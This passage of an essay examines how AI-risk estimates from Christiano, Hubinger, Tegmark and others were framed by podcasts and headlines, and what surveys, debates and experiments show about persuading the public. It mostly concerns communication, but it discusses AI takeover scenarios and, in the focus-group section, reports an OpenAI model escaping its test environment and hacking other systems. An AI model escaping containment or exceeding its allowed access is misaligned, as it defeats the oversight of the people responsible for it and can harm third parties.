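A few months later, Patel introduced Christiano as "the leading AI safety researcher" and the person whom AI companies and governments consulted about their safety plans. He asked what would make Christiano comfortable handing the future over to AI systems, pointing out that Anthropic's board might one day face that decision. Christiano replied that neither he nor Anthropic should be making it, and admitted that he hadn't fully answered the question. Patel pressed him to say what outcome he would be happy with, rather than what process should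 decide it. Christiano said that a hundred years was probably too soon to replace people with machines. He would rather each generation tried to make the next a little better, and he found it hard to describe a final destination.

Patel's persistence suggests that he respected Christiano enough to want a real answer, but not that he shared his estimate of the danger.

Three years later, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months. He expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it could do so as early as 2027.

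Patel said he had been debating the question with people on and off the podcast, but his main reason was progress in mathematics. He said that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the Millennium problem without being able to do either.

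He then argued that this limitation would matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a proof without new ideas may disappoint them, but AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training method works. A system that keeps trying ideas could find many methods that work.

The comparison isn't perfect, because checking a proof takes little computing power, whereas testing a training method may take a great deal. But Patel also cited evidence about AI research itself, including METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel also cited a sevenfold rise in what OpenAI's heaviest users spent each day on coding agents, though this increase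 in use doesn't show how much they got out of the agents.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said he had spent the previous year and a half as one of the main people arguing that models' poor ability to learn limited their usefulness. He still thought it was naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could do all office work. He had changed his mind mainly about how quickly AI could automate AI research and what would follow.

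Seeing what the systems could do moved Patel in 2026, not Christiano's manner or anyone else's. He had already heard the arguments at great length by the end of 2023. Adams, by contrast, had been shaken in a single afternoon by an argument he couldn't answer. Patel's essay was also about expecting superintelligence soon, which is different from expecting it to end in disaster.

Three days after publishing it, Patel released his second interview with Christiano. He began by asking for Christiano's assessment of the situation and let him talk. When Christiano described a severe risk over the next 6–12 months, Patel checked that he meant a risk of AI taking over, then asked how large it was. Mowshowitz noticed that Patel gave Christiano more room to deliver an urgent message than guests usually get on the show. Patel still asked why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

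Even so, he left the condition "if nobody slowed down" out of the title, *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*. He explained in his introduction that Christiano gave this a one-in-three chance under that condition. The word "could" is consistent with a chance of one in three, but also with one in a thousand.

### One interview, three headlines

Reporters had treated Christiano's first Bankless interview the same way, but had less space to explain. On 3 May 2023, nine days after the episode's general release, three news outlets published articles about it with very different headlines.

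Bove, writing for Fortune, cited the 10–20% chance that AI would take over and leave many or most people dead. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023) and Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* (2023), for the Independent, cited the 50% chance of "doom" instead.

| Article | Headline figure | Missing from the headline | In the article |
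|---|---|---|---|
| Bove | 10–20% | The higher figure for "doom" | Both figures, with the danger placed in the "near future" |
| Business Insider | 50% | "Up to", and the condition that human-level AI has arrived | Both figures and the condition |
| Cuthbertson | 50% | "Up to", and the condition that human-level AI has arrived | The 50% and the condition, but never the 10–20% |

All three reporters quoted Christiano correctly, but the headlines about 50% left out that his "doom" included futures in which most people survive. Cuthbertson made this worse by writing that Christiano saw a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity".

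Christiano's 50% figure was also conditional. It applied to the period shortly after AI reaches human level, and he didn't say when that would be. If a reader thinks there is a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, a 50% chance of doom once it arrives means a 20% chance of doom from AI that arrives by then. The headlines made the 50% figure seem to apply already, and Bove's "near future" did much the same to the lower figure.

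Business Insider came closest to explaining why Christiano's overall figure was higher than his figure for a deadly takeover. It quoted his comment that, if the world changes within about a year of powerful AI, many things "may feel like AI problems" because they happen so soon afterwards. But the article didn't say that this explained the gap, and few readers would have worked it out themselves. Bove was the only one of the three to quote people who thought such fears were exaggerated, including Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who called a sudden overnight catastrophe "utterly impossible".

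Christiano had already tried to prevent this kind of confusion. In April, before any of these articles appeared, he published a post because people had misread figures from a podcast. None of the articles mentioned it. The post might not have helped a reporter in a hurry, since even on a forum full of people used to probabilities, one reader had to make a chart to see how the categories overlapped, and another asked whether "dying" meant literally everyone.

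Astral Codex Ten had already listed the lower figure on 13 March, six weeks before the interview came out. Christiano's 10–20% was below the average of about 30% that Alexander gave for people working on alignment, and far below Yudkowsky's figure of over 90%. Hoffman and the reporters treated the number as a reason to sound the alarm, though to people in the field it made Christiano one of the less worried experts.

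It probably became a story in May partly because of Christiano's connection with OpenAI. Cuthbertson exaggerated this by calling him one of the creators of ChatGPT. Christiano had helped invent the training method behind it, but he left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT was released. The other probable reason was that Geoffrey Hinton, often called the godfather of AI and later a Nobel laureate, had just left Google and begun warning about the technology. His concern made a 10–20% chance of catastrophe sound less eccentric, and both Bove and Cuthbertson quoted him.

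### Ten per cent in September 2026

Much the same thing happened on a far larger scale in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, supported him publicly, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control.

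Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* pointed out that influential people in AI had been giving similar figures for years. People were alarmed to discover that researchers routinely discussed such odds and kept working. Some saw Hubinger's post as a terrible public relations mistake. Others suspected Anthropic of using fear to market its products, weeks before a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

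Axios attributed the reaction to a difference in language. It said AI researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect", in which 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology nobody has built before, while most other people hear a 10% chance of death as an unacceptable danger. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company didn't know how to fix it.

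The comparison is unfair in one way, because engineers can estimate the risk of flying from millions of earlier flights, but there are no earlier superintelligences to learn from. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and readers who took it for a measurement gave it too much authority. Another careful researcher could look at the same evidence and say 2% or 50%.

The people who were horrified by Hubinger's post didn't need to treat the estimate as a measurement to be alarmed. If Boeing's head of safety said that a new aircraft was so unusual that its 10% risk of crashing was only a guess, few passengers would feel better about boarding. Uncertainty about a number is a reason to rely on it less, but it can also be a reason not to take the risk. Leahy made this point in 2023 with his comparison to drunk drivers. Those horrified by the post reached his conclusion from an estimate much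 closer to Christiano's.

They were more likely to make the mistake of treating everyone's percentages as answers to the same question. Axios listed Hinton's 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction alongside Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's figure had a ten-year limit, but the article gave no time frame for the other two. It introduced all of them as odds of an AI "catastrophe", so a reader could easily have concluded that Amodei was more worried about extinction than Hinton.

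The article also quoted Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week. It left out his percentages and used his warning about building superintelligence without better alignment, which was just as frightening with his "if" included.

### The Hinton Lecture

Reporters were less careful with his Toronto lectures in November. Gibbs (2026) opened her Newsweek article, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, with his words, "I think for most people in this room". The headline changed "most people in this room" to "you" and dropped "I think". In its one-line description of the article, Newsweek was milder than the headline, writing that an AI accident "could" be the most likely cause of death for "many people".

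Christiano's sentence means that AI is more likely to kill someone than any other single cause, which is a weaker claim than the near-certain death it seems to predict. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there. The statement could therefore be true of a typical member of the audience if their chance of dying because of AI was not much above 25%. It is less likely to be true of an elderly reader, who has more chance of dying of something else first, so changing "most people in this room" to "you" altered the claim.

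Wilkins (2026) began the Futurism article *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* by saying that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" of avoiding an AI takeover over the next year or so. Christiano's coin flip was for three years of the most reckless course, but Wilkins presented it as the best anyone could hope for. Two paragraphs later, Wilkins quoted the condition in full, so an attentive reader could have spotted the mistake.

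Wilkins also reported that Christiano thought there was "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, problems with misaligned AI would stop people from going about their lives normally, leaving them dead, enslaved or suffering from "collateral damage". The headline mentioned death and slavery but left out the collateral damage and the 20%. The 20% figure is easy to confuse with the others, but it is compatible with the lower figure for a takeover that he gave Patel a few days later because, as in 2023, the larger number covered a wider range of outcomes.

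Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely and largely shares Christiano's concerns, kept the conditions Christiano had attached to his estimate. His summary gave a 50% chance of disaster "if we press ahead as fast as we can". He also told readers that Christiano's words mattered more than his own commentary and suggested they consider reading the whole interview. His summary shows that a writer can keep such conditions, at least with plenty of space and readers who already care about them.

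Wilkins's main complaint was about Christiano himself. He asked why researchers who believed that their companies' products could wipe out humanity weren't spending every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". The question doesn't show that Christiano's estimates were wrong, and Wilkins overlooks the possibility that Christiano joined the board to reduce the danger. But the question is natural for someone who considers a 20% risk an emergency, and stating the number more carefully wouldn't answer it.

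In May 2023, all three headlines mentioned Christiano's past at OpenAI, which gave people a reason to listen to him. By November 2026, Wilkins was citing Christiano's position at OpenAI to question his sincerity. Hubinger had faced the same suspicion in September from people who thought his warning was an advertisement for Anthropic.

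## What surveys and votes show about audiences

Nobody appears to have tested these podcast episodes against one another. To find out whether Christiano, Leahy or Tegmark was the most persuasive, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear one of the speakers or an unrelated programme, and question everyone before and afterwards. The existing studies used news items, a debate, a lecture and short written messages, so they are only indirect evidence about the podcasts.

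The surveys and votes also measured different things. Awareness, belief, trust and support for a policy can each change without the others. Suppose a woman who has never considered that AI could cause human extinction listens to Leahy. She may become aware of the idea without believing it. She may raise her estimate of the danger from 1% to 10% but trust Leahy less because he sounds too sure of himself. She may have wanted the government to regulate AI all along because she is worried about her job.

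The only direct reactions to the episodes are online comments. Most of the 20 or so displayed with the Future of Life Institute episode of 20 April 2023 are admiring. One viewer called Leahy "so reasonable it's funny", and another enjoyed how happy he seemed while talking about the end of humanity. A critic liked him but thought he was too trusting of the Pentagon. These people chose to watch a long interview about AI risk and comment on it, while viewers who found Leahy tiresome could have turned it off, so the comments don't show how common these reactions were.

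### News items before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, ran the tests closest to the comparison needed. In its first study, 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands each read an article or watched a video about AI risk. The group reported that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

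In April 2023 it tested seven newer items on 350 US residents, with 50 people for each item. Participants answered three questions before and after:

- Which three events could cause human extinction in the next 100 years? The Observatory counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up.
- How likely is AI to cause human extinction in that time?
- How concerned are you about this, from 0 to 10?

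| Item | People who became more aware | Rise in average extinction estimate, in points | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME article by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video of the White House's response | About 30% | 8 | 0.7 |
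| Fox News article about Geoffrey Hinton | About 30% | 4 | 0.9 |
| TIME article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Between about 30% and 48% | 4 | 1.3 |

None of these items featured Christiano, Leahy or Tegmark, and neither did the earlier ones the Observatory lists, which included clips of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The closest are the interviews with Russell and Marcus, who both argued for a pause. Those interviews are some evidence that Tegmark's request for a pause could raise people's concern, but they don't show how well he made it.

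Yudkowsky's article calling for AI development to be shut down came first on only one of the three measures, the extinction estimates. On awareness, it trailed The Economist by 24 people to 26. Its lead in the extinction estimates is more interesting because the other TIME article had much less effect, and the magazine can't explain that difference. But the groups were small. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, an invented but plausible figure, two equally persuasive articles would differ by seven points or more about 8% of the time. With seven items to compare, one or two gaps of that size would not be surprising.

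The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets worked better, and that well-known figures and professors may have helped. More than 80% of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, The Economist and TIME, compared with 55% for the Fox News article and 62% for the video. The results fit the idea about famous speakers less well, because Hinton was probably the most eminent scientist in the set, yet the article about him was among the weakest on every measure. His cautious wording, that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, may not explain this. The White House video raised the average estimate twice as much as his article did, and it contained nothing like Yudkowsky's bluntness.

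All these tests also lacked a control group. Participants who list three causes of extinction, watch a video about AI and then answer the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers want. Some might also change their answers just because they have had longer to think. A control group that watched something unrelated would show how much of the change happens without the AI video.

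*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll of about 570 Americans in which the research group AI Impacts included a control argument. Some participants read, as a reason to think AI threatened humanity, that it might contribute a great deal to music production. This was one of the worst of the 11 arguments at raising people's estimates of disaster, but they rated it the third most compelling. Someone who praises an argument about AI risk may therefore not have been persuaded by it.

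### Tegmark at the Munk Debate

Tegmark is the only one of the three whose audience voted before and after hearing him. In Toronto on 22 June 2023, he and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio debated Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, arguing that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The official page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a three-point swing against Tegmark's side, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners under the debate's rules.

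Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that 67% of the audience agreed with the motion at the start and 33% disagreed, while 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. The final result was 64% in favour and 36% against. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied, and if supporters of the motion were slightly less likely to reply, the figures could have moved without anyone changing their mind.

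The vote measured only the net change in opinion, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. Munk Debates (2023) shared an article with the summary that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the true share could be higher. If both sides were equally persuasive and won over one in ten of their opponents, Tegmark and Bengio would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, leaving them with 63.6%, which rounds to the official result. A side that starts with two-thirds of the room has more people to lose, so a three-point drop is weak evidence that it argued worse.

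Most people in the hall still accepted the motion, but they didn't have to say how likely they thought the threat was. According to von Wendt's summary, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun thought it was as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. A listener whose estimate fell from 90% to 15% during the evening could have voted for the motion both times.

The vote also can't separate Tegmark's effect on the audience from Bengio's. Von Wendt, who agreed with them and admitted to being heavily biased, thought their arguments were far stronger but that LeCun and Mitchell came across as convincing. One commenter became more worried because of Bengio but accused Tegmark of attacking straw men and regretted that the organisers had invited him. Von Wendt also speculated that LeCun had seemed moderate beside Mitchell, who was more dismissive, and that pairing Bengio with Yudkowsky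 might have worked better. If such contrasts matter, Christiano may have benefited from appearing on Bankless after Yudkowsky, but the Munk vote doesn't test this.

### Soares at Harvard

Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, had a more receptive audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who put other people's objections to him, and finished by taking audience questions.

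In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked listeners how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That jump looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges. The median answer moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", which the researchers treated as 50% and 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

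Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. All these groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up. The podcast hosts reacted similarly: Yudkowsky shook Adams and Hoffman, who knew little about AI, but didn't convince Patel. Ten experts are too few to show that expertise makes people resistant to such arguments, though, and these experts may have been unmoved because they had heard the arguments before, not because they had found flaws in them.

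The listeners were also unusual. Even before the talk, their median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with a similar question, though that question didn't ask the researchers to assume that companies would be left alone. The listeners had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. Soares also helped measure the effect of his own talk, and there was no control group.

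Unlike in Toronto, nobody at Harvard was trying to win the argument for the other side. Kestin raised objections, but Soares could answer each one. When AI Impacts printed counterarguments underneath its arguments and left them unanswered, 21 people lowered their estimates of the chance of disaster, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. In the main poll, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. Christiano often volunteered the case against his own view, so he may have alarmed fewer people than if he had left it out, though someone who cares about accuracy would probably accept that.

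### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Researchers have tested more directly whether speakers lose trust by admitting they are unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four experiments with 4,249 people. In one, some participants read that about 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read either that the true number was between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, or that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

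Across the topics in that experiment, average trust in the figure on a seven-point scale was 4.52 when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.31 with a numerical range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between no uncertainty and the range was small enough to be chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell slightly with the vague sentence and didn't fall with the range. The researchers then changed a live BBC News article about unemployment, and the 1,531 readers who answered their questions trusted the figure and the statisticians about equally whether or not they saw a range.

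With all four experiments combined, giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number but hardly affected trust in its source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with Covid statistics in a survey of 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*.

Those experiments were about present facts, whereas Christiano was making forecasts. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies of forecasts, with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice before predicting an uncertain event. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mind advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

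The word "probably" was an exception. Participants disliked hearing it from an adviser who seemed confident, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. In all but one of the later studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people were at least somewhat more likely to use a forecast in place of their own when it came with a range.

So Christiano probably lost little trust by giving percentages, but he may have lost more by calling them "pretty made up". Leahy's confident manner may have helped him, but participants preferred advice that admitted uncertainty, which suggests that he could have given more probabilities without losing listeners. In his 2026 Toronto lectures, Christiano gave a firm warning followed by definitions, which was closer to the combination these experiments support.

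This is still very different from podcasts about extinction. Unemployment figures come from surveys with a known margin of error, but nobody can calculate one for Christiano's 22%. A listener may also trust an expert's honesty but be appalled by what he is doing, as many people were when Hubinger gave his 10% in September 2026.

### The wording and subject of warnings

Leahy and Tegmark both compared AI to aliens. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested the effect of related language, which gives AI human qualities, on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Some participants read an article saying that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read a version without the human qualities, which said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on their opinions about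 AI.

Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks, and some of their opinions did change. They came to see AI as worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the results fit a real change than no change, was about 37 for safety testing and more than 147,000 for AI's effect on society.

The evidence was too weak to show whether the Doomsday packet changed views on whether people might lose control of AI, the belief closest to these speakers' argument. Hou and colleagues concluded that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is reasonable for this one feature of style, but they didn't compare calm and urgent versions of the packet, which would have been much more relevant to Christiano and Leahy.

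*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared messages about AI on six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw 18 short messages, four at a time, and each time chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came fourth.

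The researchers, most of whom worked for advocacy groups, argued that people push away reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a disaster that has never happened. They thought the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book was likely to provoke that reaction. The Harvard audience became more worried after a talk about the same book, but those listeners had chosen to come and nobody asked whether they would sign anything, so their response doesn't refute the researchers. The test also forced people to rank the messages, so even the lowest-ranked message could have had some effect.

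The following summer, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found these warnings fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced them with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible.

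Focus groups are small, and Engagious also made other changes to the script, for example adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. But AI Impacts had also found that an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective of its arguments. One commenter suggested this was because the appeal mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, which was lower than many participants' own earlier estimates. Together, these results give some reason to doubt that the speakers' credentials, which hosts and reporters liked to emphasise, did much to persuade the public. In 2023 the speakers had no such incident to describe, and Leahy's story about AutoGPT came closest.

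The August groups didn't believe many of the promises that AI would transform health, food production and the economy. Those promises came from a script opposing regulation, so similar promises may have sounded different coming from Tegmark, who also called for restrictions.

### Awareness and support for regulation

Public awareness of AI as a possible cause of human extinction has risen steeply since 2022. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction, and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware. In a post on the earlier surveys, Otto reported that 7% were aware in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the next survey. The latest figure is 34%, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

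Otto said each survey had 300 people, which gives a margin of error of about four points either way for a result near 15%. The small rise between 2023 and 2024 could therefore be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is much too big for that. The surveys can't show who or what caused it. ChatGPT, the pause letter and hundreds of interviews all came within a few months, and the Observatory thinks the recent increase may be due to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI systems.

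Otto called the method rough and admitted that some participants didn't take the questions seriously. Critics of *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* objected that a ranking shows little about how large people think a risk is. The reply was that people asked for a probability will give one, sometimes a high one, even if they had never thought of the risk before.

Many people who would not think of AI as an extinction risk themselves will agree that it is one when somebody suggests it. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities put the open question to 1,452 people in Britain and estimated that 9% of adults would name AI. When the polling company YouGov gave people a list to choose from in 2023, about 17% picked AI. Kestin and Soares note that when YouGov asked US voters in July 2023 whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, 70% agreed.

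Support for regulation is higher still, and much of it doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause extinction. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and an off switch is easy to support when nobody mentions its drawbacks. But Engagious also found that people backed six specific measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

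Those measures were much milder than the halt Leahy wanted. Otto thought majority support for rules aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely when awareness stood at 24%. However, people who were aware of the risk often supported a government-imposed pause, as did some who weren't. In the focus groups, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to the general idea of more government. Some of the conservative men raised the objection about China that Tegmark had faced in 2023. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.
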